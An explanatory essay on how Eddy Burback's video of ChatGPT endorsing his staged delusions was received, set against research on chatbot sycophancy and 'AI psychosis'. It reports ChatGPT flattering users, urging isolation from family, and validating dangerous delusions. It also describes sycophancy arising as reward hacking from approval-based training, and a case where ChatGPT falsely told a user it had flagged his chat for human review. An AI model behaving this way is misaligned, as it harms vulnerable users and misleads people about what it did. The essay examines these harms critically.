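# How Eddy Burback's video "ChatGPT made me delusional" was received

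## What Burback did in the video, and why the subject was already in the news

"ChatGPT made me delusional" is an hour-long YouTube video by the American comedian Eddy Burback that was online by 3 November 2025. In it, Burback tells OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that he was the smartest baby in the world in 1996, and then acts on its advice. Newspapers had reported for much of 2025 on people who lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI had publicly withdrawn a version of ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

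Burback makes comic commentary about pop culture, and some of his best-known work follows a silly premise to its end. He visited and reviewed every Rainforest Cafe in North America, according to VidCon's convention profile, *Eddy Burback*. Castany's *Who is Eddy Burback?* put his YouTube following at 2.1 million in mid-2025.

### From the opening claim to the desert

Burback claimed to have been the smartest baby of 1996. The fan-written wiki Fandom gives his birthday as 28 November 1996, which would make him about a month old at the end of that year. He also told ChatGPT that he could produce masterpieces and solve complex equations before his first birthday, according to *ChatGPT Plays Along With YouTuber's Delusions, Things Turn Dark Fast* (Miller, 2025), the fullest written account of the video. He expected the chatbot to push back, but it agreed enthusiastically within two messages.

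ChatGPT's advice then got much worse. Miller reports that it told Burback to eat baby food, pray to a rock and leave for the desert. It also told him to cut off his family and friends, and to stop letting his twin brother see where he was. The twin, Tony, has run a YouTube channel with Burback since 2021. Boing Boing, a culture blog that urged its readers to watch the video, also lists a move to an RV in the middle of nowhere and a plan to amplify Burback's brainwaves by tapping into radio towers. Walker (2025), a viewer who wrote a short blog note titled *ChatGPT made me delusional*, also mentions a risk of electrocution but doesn't say which instruction carried it. Burback did go to the desert, where he ate the baby food on camera and made a show of worshipping the rocks.

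Accounts differ on how much of this ChatGPT came up with. Boing Boing attributes nearly all of it to the chatbot, which used a single comic belief as a launching point for everything else. Miller gives Burback a larger part, writing that he "deliberately fed ChatGPT increasingly absurd claims". In Miller's account, Burback also spoke first on the most serious matter, the break with his family, by suggesting that his loved ones did not understand his "genius". ChatGPT then went further and encouraged him to pull away from them.

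It is harder to tell whether the desert, the baby food, the rock and the towers were ChatGPT's ideas or Burback's. Both writers credit ChatGPT with the proposals, but neither reproduces the messages that came just before. If Burback had asked, say, whether his diet as a baby had helped his mind, ChatGPT would have been going along with a leading question when it proposed baby food. The proposal would be more worrying if he had asked only what to do next, because the chatbot would have come up with it on its own.

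Walker noticed that ChatGPT kept offering claims that could be true but almost certainly were not, one after another. This helps to explain how a conversation can move gradually from a clever baby to radio towers. Miller also says the voice mode, in which ChatGPT speaks aloud with human-sounding inflections, made the exchange feel disturbingly real.

Miller writes that ChatGPT at no point questioned the story or suggested that Burback might need help, but later reports in the same article that GPT-5, which briefly replaced the older GPT-4o during this period, did suggest psychological services. Miller's first statement can therefore apply only to GPT-4o.

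### What Burback was after, and how much was performance

The written accounts paraphrase Burback's purpose without quoting him. Miller says Burback wanted to understand "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. *Her* (2026), a student post from Cornell College, says he wanted to see how easy it was to fall into it. Boing Boing says he first intended the video as a comedy, and that he decided to create a delusion deliberately to better see how one forms.

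Walker, who admits to having listened more than watched, praises the edit warmly, but neither Walker nor Miller nor Boing Boing reports how many exchanges Burback recorded or how he chose the ones in the hour-long video. The selection matters because a comedian keeps the funniest replies rather than the typical ones an investigator would keep. Viewers can learn from the video that ChatGPT gave these replies, but not how often it would give them to someone else.

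None of the three takes the title literally either. Miller writes that Burback "pretended" to worship the rocks. Boing Boing calls him a relatively mentally sound person who knew reality from fiction, but says the experience still affected him deeply, largely without his intending it. That is the most interesting claim anyone makes about his state of mind, but Boing Boing leaves it vague. Loneliness would be an ordinary reaction to being alone in a desert, but a moment of real belief would be much more surprising, because it would mean that flattery can work even on someone who set out to provoke it.

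### Sycophancy and memory

Burback was provoking sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode that brought the word into general use, stresses that a sycophantic chatbot agrees even with views that are false, unethical or harmful.

That episode took place in spring 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it a week later. OpenAI's notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". When one user complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, it praised the complaint as a sign of unusual self-awareness. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. So months before Burback's video appeared, people were already pretending to be in a dangerous state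 of mind to see how the chatbot would reply.

In a second post, OpenAI explained part of what had gone wrong. Developers train a chatbot by scoring its answers and adjusting the model towards those that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score should measure. In this case, it learned to please people immediately, whether or not it was helping them.

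The *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's written rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, which bears on Miller's remark that ChatGPT "is built to be agreeable, not truthful". The agreeableness was a by-product of training on approval. OpenAI failed to prevent it and, by Georgetown Law's account, released the update despite recognised issues. This doesn't excuse the company, but it means the behaviour can vary a good deal from one update to the next. The rollback removed a single update and returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

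Viewers also need to know about ChatGPT's memory features, which carry facts about the user, or content from past chats, into new conversations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had been suspicious of memory from the start, describes it as using the context of earlier conversations to influence the next response. If a user claims on Monday to have been a genius as a baby, ChatGPT can draw on that claim in a new chat on Thursday without him having to make his case again. OpenAI said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Willison also treated memory as a possible contributor, not the established cause.

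### Delusional spirals

A chatbot's repeated agreement can produce a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief turn by turn. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether this can happen only to careless or gullible people. An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who revises each belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given his assumptions about where the evidence comes from.

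Some made-up numbers show how even a careful reasoner could go wrong. Suppose a man puts the odds that he has made a great discovery at one to a thousand. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as it is if he is wrong. Each agreeing reply then doubles his odds:

odds after *n* agreeing replies = (1/1000) × 2ⁿ

After ten replies the odds are 1,024 to 1,000, or slightly better than even. But a thoroughly sycophantic chatbot would have agreed whether he was right or wrong, so the ten replies gave him no evidence. His arithmetic was correct, but he mistakenly treated the chatbot's replies as independent evidence.

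In the paper's model, making the chatbot stick to facts reduced spiralling but did not end it, because the chatbot could still select facts that favoured the user's idea. Under the model's assumptions, sycophancy is enough to start a spiral, but the model cannot measure how often that happens to real people.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a number of real conversations with chatbots. Many of the users came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, and some believed that they had supernatural powers or had found a new scientific theory. A chatbot flattered one user extensively during long pseudo-philosophical conversations. Another user's exchanges became increasingly ritualised. A third user shared articles and the accounts of people they knew as outside evidence. The chatbot dismissed it all and persuaded the user that they were in danger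 because they had discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress.

Burback's video also includes flattery, ritual and distrust of outsiders, in the praise for his genius as a baby, the prayers to a rock and the advice to cut off his family. But Burback was acting out the user's half of the loop, so the conversation could continue without his belief growing.

### Why clinicians dispute the term "AI psychosis"

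*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms in association with intensive or prolonged use of generative AI, and notes that it is not a recognised diagnosis. The media did most to spread the term. The main clinical argument is about what explains the association, though the name seems to presume that AI is the cause. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes a cycle in which useful everyday chats build trust, which leads to more personal subjects and longer sessions. It lists loneliness and a lack of human support as contributing factors. The paper considers it equally plausible that people who are already vulnerable turn to the chatbot heavily, and that this use then makes their condition worse.

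*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports on a man who used a chatbot at length to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot recast his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. Drugs, mania and the chatbot's encouragement were all present, which makes the causes hard to separate, though the report's title puts the drugs first. The man had delusions and disturbed sleep but no hallucinations, a pattern also found in press accounts of other cases. The report mentions "AI-associated delusional disorder" as an alternative name.

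Writers also use the word "psychosis" in different senses. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* draws on a school of psychiatry that sees psychosis mainly as a change in how a person relates to themselves and the world, and only secondarily as a set of odd beliefs. On that view, a strange idea picked up from a chatbot would not by itself count as psychosis. The article still uses "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label, but it proposes no new syndrome and makes no causal claims. Everyday usage is far looser, and in TechRadar's *'They find themselves obsessed, forgoing sleep and self-care'* (2026), the journalist Becca Caddy objects to people applying a serious clinical word to anyone who seems to rely on AI too much.

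### The reports that viewers already knew

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes the case of Anthony Tan, a 26-year-old software developer in Toronto who came to believe, through talking to ChatGPT, that his world was simulated, and who then spent three weeks as a psychiatric inpatient. Michigan Public (2026) describes that of Allan Brooks, who warned the authorities in two countries about security threats that the chatbot claimed he had discovered.

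Some of the 2025 reports describe advice close to what Burback received. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) collects cases from the press, including one in which a chatbot encouraged an adult with bipolar disorder to cut off the people who were helping. In another, a mother reported that a chatbot had told her son to stop taking his prescribed medication and described his parents as dangerous. In a third, ChatGPT repeatedly validated a man's fears of persecution, and he later killed his mother and himself.

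In 2025, OpenAI published its own estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is roughly 560,000 people. The estimate does not show how many of them were ill before they used ChatGPT, and *An Echo Chamber of One* says it is impossible to tell whether the signs amount to psychosis or to delusions associated with AI.

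First-hand accounts have also appeared on social media. The Daily Dot covered a video in which a TikTok user named Duncan said ChatGPT had convinced him that his allergy medicine enhanced his psychic abilities and that he was a federal agent and a shape-shifting being from several dimensions. He had started using ChatGPT to help him make content.

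## How viewers, the press and other YouTubers responded from November 2025 on

No reliable, dated count of the video's views, likes or comments is available, and none of the people who wrote about it gave one. The closest substitute is the average for Burback's channel before the video came out. vidIQ's *Eddy Burback YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) lists 173.8 million views across 86 videos on 6 June 2025, or about two million views per video.

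This average is a rough guide at best. Burback opened the channel in 2011, so some of the 86 videos may have had years to collect views, and a few hits can pull an average well above what most uploads get. Still, the channel gained about 1.6 million views in the thirty days to 6 June, even though vidIQ put its upload rate at zero videos a week. A new video would therefore have started with a large audience, and this one probably reached hundreds of thousands of people and quite possibly millions, but that is a guess from the channel's history.

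The video also ran for an hour, nearly twice the channel's average of 34.5 minutes. Even a high view count would not show how many people watched to the end.

### Comedy and dread

Boing Boing recommended the video in a short post on 3 November 2025, the earliest known write-up. It called the video "one of the most harrowing looks" at what chatbots can do to the mind, and found it striking that the project had started out as a comedy. It warned that the hour-long video is hard to get through but called it "absolutely essential" viewing.

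An essay on YouTube went further, with a title that calls the video the first great horror "movie" about ChatGPT and AI psychosis. The surviving part of its description mentions "existential dread". Others found the video funny. Ward, in *LLMs, Creativity, and Experience*, a 2026 newsletter essay, recommends it as "darkly funny", and Miller found the desert scenes obviously absurd. A viewer can laugh at a comedian playing a scene and still be frightened by the thought of someone doing the same thing in earnest. Boing Boing and Miller both ask their readers to imagine such a person.

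In his blog note of 12 November, Walker admired the video's "wild idea" and its editing. He had mostly listened to the video, so his praise for the editing must rest largely on its pacing and sound. He was surprised by how easily ChatGPT kept the conspiracy going and how ready it seemed at any moment to blame the people closest to Burback.

Several others were also surprised by how readily ChatGPT agreed with Burback. Miller stressed that it began agreeing with him after only two messages. The Cornell College student, writing in 2026, concluded from the video that falling into AI psychosis is "pretty easy". That is a much bigger claim than what the video shows, which is how easily ChatGPT went along with a man who was pretending.

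### What the writers concluded about ChatGPT

Boing Boing argued that if the experience could shake a fairly healthy man, people who are already struggling must be in far more danger. For them, it said, ChatGPT is a "worst enemy disguised as their best friend". This holds only if Burback was affected in the same way as an ill person would be, but less severely, and the post describes the effect on him too vaguely for a reader to check. It also appeals to real violent incidents without naming any.

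Miller's article appeared on 15 November on the website of the Australian radio station 7XS. It takes from the video the lesson that a chatbot designed to be agreeable will also agree with a delusion. Miller adds that when the newer model suggested psychological services, users could switch back to the older, more compliant one, which puts some of the responsibility on OpenAI's product choices. If users could do this, the safer model did little for those who most wanted agreement.

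The rest of Miller's case comes from outside the video. The article mentions a person who believed they had invented revolutionary mathematics, and a suicide in which ChatGPT had encouraged isolation. It also cites warnings from mental health experts but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether any of them had seen the video. Miller ends with the phrase about a worst enemy disguised as a best friend, in quotation marks but without a source. Boing Boing had published the phrase twelve days earlier, so the two articles shouldn't count as independent verdicts, at least on the danger to people who are ill.

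The Cornell College student's essay is about *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film in which a man going through a divorce falls in love with the AI on his computer. The student asks why real people fall in love with chatbots, and offers Burback's video as evidence of how compliant chatbots are. A companion that calls every idea brilliant is easy to like and to keep talking to. This is plausible, but it extends the video to a subject that none of the written accounts says it covered. The student also says chatbots comply in order to keep people on the app, but a recording of ChatGPT's replies can show only that it complies, not why.

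The student ends the essay by saying that AI should not be available to the public. Little of the argument for this comes from the video, as the essay also complains about damage to water supplies and about lazy writing. The essay is the only known student response, and nothing in it suggests that a teacher assigned the video.

Theodora Ward makes the fullest argument about why chatbots flatter, in an essay for the newsletter of the Genuine Intelligence Project, which is run by the North Carolina branch of the American Association of University Professors. Ward traces the flattery to training on people's preferences, which OpenAI also gave as part of its explanation after the GPT-4o update, and points out that people do not always prefer what is good for them. Ward cites *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which found that users preferred and trusted sycophantic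 replies. Ward argues that AI psychosis should not be treated as an unfortunate side effect, because companies deliberately chose the human-like warmth that brings people back.

Ward brings Burback into this argument only in a parenthesis, to show how quickly a conversation can get out of hand. Ward has just described a man facing stalking charges whom ChatGPT had called the third-greatest human alive, and goes on to say that anyone who uses a chatbot will recognise a milder form of the same fawning. Ward relies on the video less than Boing Boing does, and uses it for a point it can better support. One filmed conversation is enough to show that ChatGPT could behave like this, but a claim about what such conversations do to ill people needs evidence from ill people.

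### Ward's complaint about the title

Ward is also the only named writer known to have expressed a reservation. Ward calls the title "ChatGPT Made Me Delusional" "clickbait" because the video was "a knowing experiment". The complaint is mild and comes straight after the recommendation, but it conflicts with Boing Boing's view that Burback was deeply affected without meaning to be. If Boing Boing is right, the title exaggerates something that did happen to him, rather than describing a part he played while staying in control throughout.

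Ward also disagrees with the earlier accounts about where the delusion came from. Ward writes that the chatbot led Burback to the idea that he was the smartest baby born in 1996, while Boing Boing and Miller both say that he brought the idea to ChatGPT. The difference matters because inventing a delusion for a user is worse than accepting one the user supplies. The earlier version is more likely to be right, because both articles are about the video and begin with that claim, while Ward mentions it in passing. Ward may have been thinking of the next step, since the essay describes Burback's goal as proving the claim scientifically, and ChatGPT could well have given him that goal.

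No named writer has defended ChatGPT against the video or argued that Burback got the replies he was trying to get. The objection is obvious and deserves an answer even if nobody has published it, but most of the people who wrote about the video had little inclination to raise it. The student wants AI withdrawn from the public, and Ward writes for a project that encourages people to refuse it. Ward argues that nobody needs to use a chatbot to understand what is wrong with it, any more than they need to become addicted to cigarettes to understand what is wrong with smoking. Burback's video suits readers who hold that view because they can see how the chatbot behaves without using it.

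### Reaction videos and a year-end list

Other YouTubers responded with reaction videos. An automated listing page gives the titles of three: one by a roboticist not named in the title, one by Rich W Campbell, and one by the streamer 39daph, who streamed hers on 25 November 2025. The page also lists the horror essay. It has no view counts and almost no information about what any of the YouTubers said. The description of 39daph's stream includes a joke about dodging copyright strikes, presumably because she was replaying someone else's footage.

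The titles show that people were still making videos about Burback's more than three weeks after it appeared. His own view count, if it were known, would leave out anyone who watched the story only on 39daph's stream. The roboticist's opinion would be useful because no one claims technical expertise in the written responses. But the title gives only a profession, and a roboticist may not know much about how developers train chatbots.

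VGU (2026), a pop-culture site, published one writer's 25 favourite video essays of 2025, and Burback's video is not among them. The list does include comedians who turn serious. The writer praises Drew Gooden, a YouTuber known for commentary on pop culture, for moving on to corporate greed. The list also covers AI, through an essay about the game *ARC Raiders* and its use of the technology. The writer remarks that there were "a million video essays about AI this year" and that chatbots are easy enough to ignore. Burback's video therefore had many competitors, and its subject was one this writer found less pressing than other uses of AI. The omission is weak evidence of anything more, because the list reflects one person's taste and VGU links to a longer playlist of 110 videos that the writer had considered.

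### Why comments would not settle the matter

YouTube comments are not necessarily a better guide to opinion than a handful of articles, because the people who comment chose to watch the video and then felt strongly enough to write. Suppose that 1,000 people watch a video and half of them are impressed. If one in twenty of the impressed viewers comments, and one in a hundred of the others, there will be 25 favourable comments and 5 unfavourable ones. The comments would be 83% favourable even though the audience was evenly divided.

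Those numbers are invented, but most viewers of any channel do stay silent. vidIQ gave Burback's channel an engagement rate of 4.38% in June 2025 and rated it excellent. If that figure measures likes and comments as a share of views, as such figures usually do, more than 95 of every 100 views brought no like or comment. Many of the earliest commenters on a popular channel are also likely to be subscribers who already enjoyed the creator's work.

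The same problem affects the written responses. Boing Boing's post and Walker's note are both recommendations, and people who were bored by the video had little reason to write about it. The near-unanimous praise shows that the video greatly impressed some people, but not what a typical viewer thought of it.

### Little press coverage, and no known reply from OpenAI

Boing Boing is the most prominent publication known to have covered the video. No national newspaper is known to have reviewed it, and no known forum thread is representative of the wider discussion. Another video from the same few days suggests that more than a few people saw it.

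On 2 November 2025, Anthony Duncan, a TikTok user who had come to believe he was a federal agent, posted a video about what had happened to him. Within three days it had more than 1.3 million views, and The Daily Dot had covered it in *I accused all my family of being Satanic* (2025). Newsweek and Frank Landymore, writing for Futurism, also covered it. Burback's videos average more views than that over their lifetimes, but Duncan's video drew more news coverage.

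Duncan's account of harm is a more likely reason for the difference than audience size. He said he had lost his job and cut himself off from the people he loved, which a reporter can write up as news, whereas Burback's video was a performance by a comedian who came home and edited it. Michigan Public covered a case similar to Duncan's, that of Allan Brooks, a Toronto man who warned two governments about imaginary security threats. He began to doubt the threats when no one responded, and stopped believing in them after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him the claims were impossible. He called the experience "the most traumatic thing in my life". Coverage of chatbot delusions in these months focused on people who said they had been harmed, so the small number of articles about Burback is a poor measure of how many people watched him.

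OpenAI is not known to have replied to the video, and none of the five people who wrote about it at any length mentions asking the company for comment. OpenAI did answer questions about the wider problem, and Michigan Public's January 2026 report includes its statement on lawsuits from November 2025. Unlike the video, those lawsuits made legal claims that the company had to deal with.

Boing Boing claimed that the experience deeply affected Burback, while Ward claimed that he knew what he was doing all along. Burback is not known to have commented publicly on the video's reception, including on which of these accounts is closer to the truth.

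## Whether a staged test shows what happens to vulnerable users

Burback never believed that he had been the smartest baby of 1996. He fed ChatGPT one absurd claim after another, had a reason to keep escalating because he needed material for an hour of comedy, and chose which replies the audience would see. ChatGPT may also have been playing along with a silly premise, as people often want a chatbot to do. If that is all it was doing, the video is poor evidence of how it would answer someone who was ill.

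The stunt's design raises this question, but no named critic appears to have published it as an objection. Ward comes closest, describing the video as a knowing experiment. Walker also noticed that Burback was steering ChatGPT, writing that he sent it "a bit off course", but he meant it as praise. The obvious reply is Miller's point that a person who was really struggling would hear the same sycophantic voice.

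### What ChatGPT had to go on

ChatGPT has no access to what a user believes. It works from the words in the conversation, whatever its memory features have carried over, and, in voice mode, perhaps the user's tone. A sincere user who typed exactly what Burback typed, with the same settings, would get the same kind of reply. The test's relevance to vulnerable users therefore depends on whether a deluded person would plausibly write messages like Burback's, not on whether he believed them himself.

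It is hard to judge how closely Burback's messages resembled a vulnerable user's, because none of the written accounts reproduces them in full. People who build tests with simulated patients also worry about realism. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a safety test in which one AI model plays a person seeking mental health support while the chatbot under test replies, and acknowledges that the test is only as good as the role-playing. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on the test, the early simulated users were unconvincing. They wrote grammatical messages several paragraphs long, sometimes put their states of mind between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely. Burback presumably wrote more like a person than that, but his messages may have shown other signs that he was a comedian performing for an audience.

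Even if ChatGPT's replies did follow the pattern of a game, that defence is weaker than it sounds, because real users don't always keep play and belief apart. A chatbot that goes along with anything resembling a game will also go along with some people who sincerely believe what they are saying. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that some delusional conversations seem to have begun as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into belief. One participant in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* started by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up convinced that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. That study's researchers also had to revise their own software many times before it could separate role-play from sincere statements.

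### What one conversation can establish

The video could support three claims: that ChatGPT can answer a user this way, that it often does, and that such answers harm people. One genuine recording is enough to establish the first.

It tells us very little about how often. Treat the whole stunt as one trial, and let *p* be the chance that ChatGPT would go along with a user who behaved like Burback. The chance of seeing it happen in a single trial is then just *p*. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which a result like this would turn up only 5% of the time:

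*p* = 0.05

Even if Burback filmed the first conversation he tried and left nothing out, ChatGPT might behave this way in only one such conversation in twenty.

Selection removes even that modest floor. If Burback had started *k* separate conversations and shown only one that worked, the bound would come from the chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ = 0.05

With twenty attempts, *p* falls to about 0.26%, or roughly one conversation in 390. Nothing suggests that he made twenty attempts, but no written account gives the number, and the bound approaches zero as *k* grows. The many agreeable replies in the video don't help much either. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, a chatbot that had endorsed a delusion was more likely to endorse one again in its next messages, so fifty such replies in one conversation can't be treated as fifty independent trials.

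In late 2025, Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and Jake Easto, a clinical psychologist in Britain's National Health Service, ran their own staged test with The Guardian. They posed as patients while talking to the free version of ChatGPT-5. Their characters came partly from role-play exercises in training textbooks, according to Macao News, and included a suicidal teenager, a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder and a person with symptoms of psychosis.

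One of Morrin's characters thought he could walk through cars. When he said he had run into traffic, ChatGPT called it "next-level alignment with your destiny", Lawes reported in *ChatGPT-5 offering 'dangerous' advice to people with mental health issues* for the British radio station LBC. Easto played someone having a manic episode and found that ChatGPT mentioned mental health only briefly before engaging with the delusions. eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025) describes another character, who called himself "the next Einstein" and had discovered something named "Digitospirit". ChatGPT offered to model related crypto investments. When a character talked about purifying himself and his wife with fire, ChatGPT suggested the emergency services only after the scenario had escalated further.

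The clinicians' "next Einstein" claim resembles Burback's claim about being the smartest baby in the world, but the two clinicians knew much better than he did how a psychotic patient talks. Their test makes it harder to attribute his result to comic prompting. It was also fairer to ChatGPT, since the coverage reports that the chatbot responded well to milder conditions. But neither clinician held the beliefs they expressed, and the coverage doesn't say how many conversations they ran or what share went badly. The test therefore strengthens the claim that ChatGPT can answer this way, but doesn't show how often it does. Audits that send the same messages repeatedly to several models are better suited to estimating that rate.

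### Two users who did believe it

Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who warned two governments about imaginary security threats, came to ChatGPT with a question about pi, not a delusion. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), his question in May 2025 led to a discussion of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. In an early exchange from the New York Times's transcript, quoted in a reader's comment on the linguistics blog Language Log (2025), Brooks remarked that something seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful" and suggested that he might be one of the people meant to look through the cracks.

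The conversation lasted nearly a month. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, went through the transcripts with Brooks's permission and found more than a million words, longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. Brooks raised doubts along the way. When he pointed out that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective. After realising that the discoveries were false, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI, then pressed it on whether it really had. ChatGPT assured him that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

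Brooks, who says he had no history of mental health problems, had suicidal thoughts afterwards and went into therapy. He sued OpenAI in November 2025.

Burback supplied the delusion himself, so his test could show only whether ChatGPT would accept and enlarge it. With Brooks, ChatGPT went from an ordinary question to a grand claim without being given a delusion first. Some of its worst answers to Brooks came when he expressed doubt. Burback had no real doubts to express, and the written accounts don't describe him testing how ChatGPT would handle any. A staged test can exaggerate the danger by pushing too hard, but it can also miss dangers that depend on the user trying to find out the truth.

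*You're Not Crazy*, a clinical report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), describes a patient, Ms. A, who is closer to Burback in one respect, because she raised the idea herself. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. After 36 hours without proper sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She pressed it to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy".

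At first, ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and, as her conviction grew, reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

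Ms. A was not playing, or did not play for long, though a defender of ChatGPT might cite her phrase "magical realism energy" as proof that she was. Her case is the best answer to the complaint that Burback invited absurd replies by being absurd himself.

Her case is much weaker as evidence that ChatGPT caused the illness. She had a history of depression and anxiety, was taking a prescribed stimulant for ADHD, and had barely slept. She relapsed three months later, after her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had another stretch of poor sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". If ChatGPT's agreement had been the whole cause, a relapse should have been less likely with that model.

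### What real users' chat logs add

The March 2026 study of chat logs covers 19 people. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, defined 28 user and chatbot behaviors, and had an AI model label every message for them. They checked the labels against human judgments on 560 messages and found 77.9% accuracy. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or to what they were discussing. It told one user that ideas like theirs become "multibillion-dollar IP". The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages with any sign of sycophancy, more than 80% and more than 70%.

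These numbers make ChatGPT's enthusiasm for a genius baby look less like a fluke. Several of the 19 users, who meant what they wrote, received pages of similar praise. But the 37.5% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT flatters people like this in general, because of how the researchers found and selected participants. Some answered a survey that invited people to share chats in which a chatbot might have caused harm. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped to found. The researchers then dropped logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the sample would exclude anyone who received equally grand compliments and shrugged them off.

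A larger survey has the same limitation. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through a form on the Human Line Project's website. Morrin is the psychiatrist from the role-play test. Clinicians judged that 102 reports clearly described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of them (49%). The other 52 may include cases where the chatbot behaved well and reports that didn't mention what it wrote. The paper presents its results as an early warning signal, not as an estimate of prevalence or evidence of cause. It also isn't wholly independent support for the chat-log study, since both drew on the same community.

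### Whether the replies make delusions worse

Neither the logs nor the survey can show what would have happened to these people with a more sceptical chatbot, or with none. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them, and a chatbot might do the same. *An Echo Chamber of One* says a causal relationship has not yet been established. It also isn't obvious which reply would have been better, because flatly contradicting a delusion often doesn't work.

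The decisive experiment would have a chatbot encourage delusions in some people and not in others, which no ethics board should allow. Mehta and colleagues looked for the next best evidence in the logs of 19 users who had experienced delusional episodes. A chatbot's delusional messages improved predictions of the user's later ones by a wide margin, compared with predictions based on the user's own earlier messages alone. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

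This pattern fits Boing Boing's *How ChatGPT feeds into and enhances delusion* (2025), which describes one comic statement setting off everything that followed. Once ChatGPT had called Burback a genius, it may have needed little further prompting. But prediction doesn't prove cause, because something outside the chat, such as a run of sleepless nights, could drive both the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies. Burback's messages followed a plan, so his video can't show whether ChatGPT's replies change users' minds.

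*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, the February 2026 paper, describes an ideal reasoner who can spiral into delusion even though she is neither ill nor gullible. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and in each round she states an opinion drawn from her current beliefs. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a three-in-five chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π, it flatters her by choosing or inventing whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just given. Otherwise, it honestly reports one of the two pieces at random. She updates her beliefs as if every reply were honest.

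The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an honest chatbot. It happened significantly more often even when π was 0.1, and in half of the conversations when π was 1. A user who knew that the chatbot might be flattering her was much less likely to become convinced, but was still at some risk when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels, the flattery was obvious enough for her to discount it. Brooks, however, came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him and carried on anyway.

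These results depend on a very isolated user, who learns about the question only from the chatbot and has no friends or search engine to consult. She also starts out thinking either answer is equally likely, which is reasonable for a question she knows nothing about but not for whether she was the smartest baby in the world. Spirals are rarer when she starts with more confidence in the truth. The loop requires her to say what she actually believes. Burback did not do this, so his video is not evidence for or against the model.

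### Why 0.07% is not a rate of harm

OpenAI has far more data than any of these researchers. It published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025, about a week before the earliest known write-up of Burback's video. In it, the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The estimate counts signs of illness in what users write, regardless of what caused the illness. It could include a man who has had psychosis for ten years and mentions people he believes are persecuting him while asking an unrelated question, even if ChatGPT responded appropriately. It may also include people who aren't ill. OpenAI explains that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of such rare conversations. If its system wrongly flagged one unaffected user in every 2,000, those errors alone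 would come to 0.05% of users, or most of the estimated 0.07%. The company also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The figure could also miss people ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI focused on psychosis and mania, and treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal. Someone like Brooks, who held a false belief for weeks while calmly discussing mathematics, might not have been flagged for either condition. Measuring a rate of harm would require following similar people over time, some using an agreeable chatbot and others a sceptical one or none, and comparing how many became ill or got worse. OpenAI's estimate includes no such comparison.

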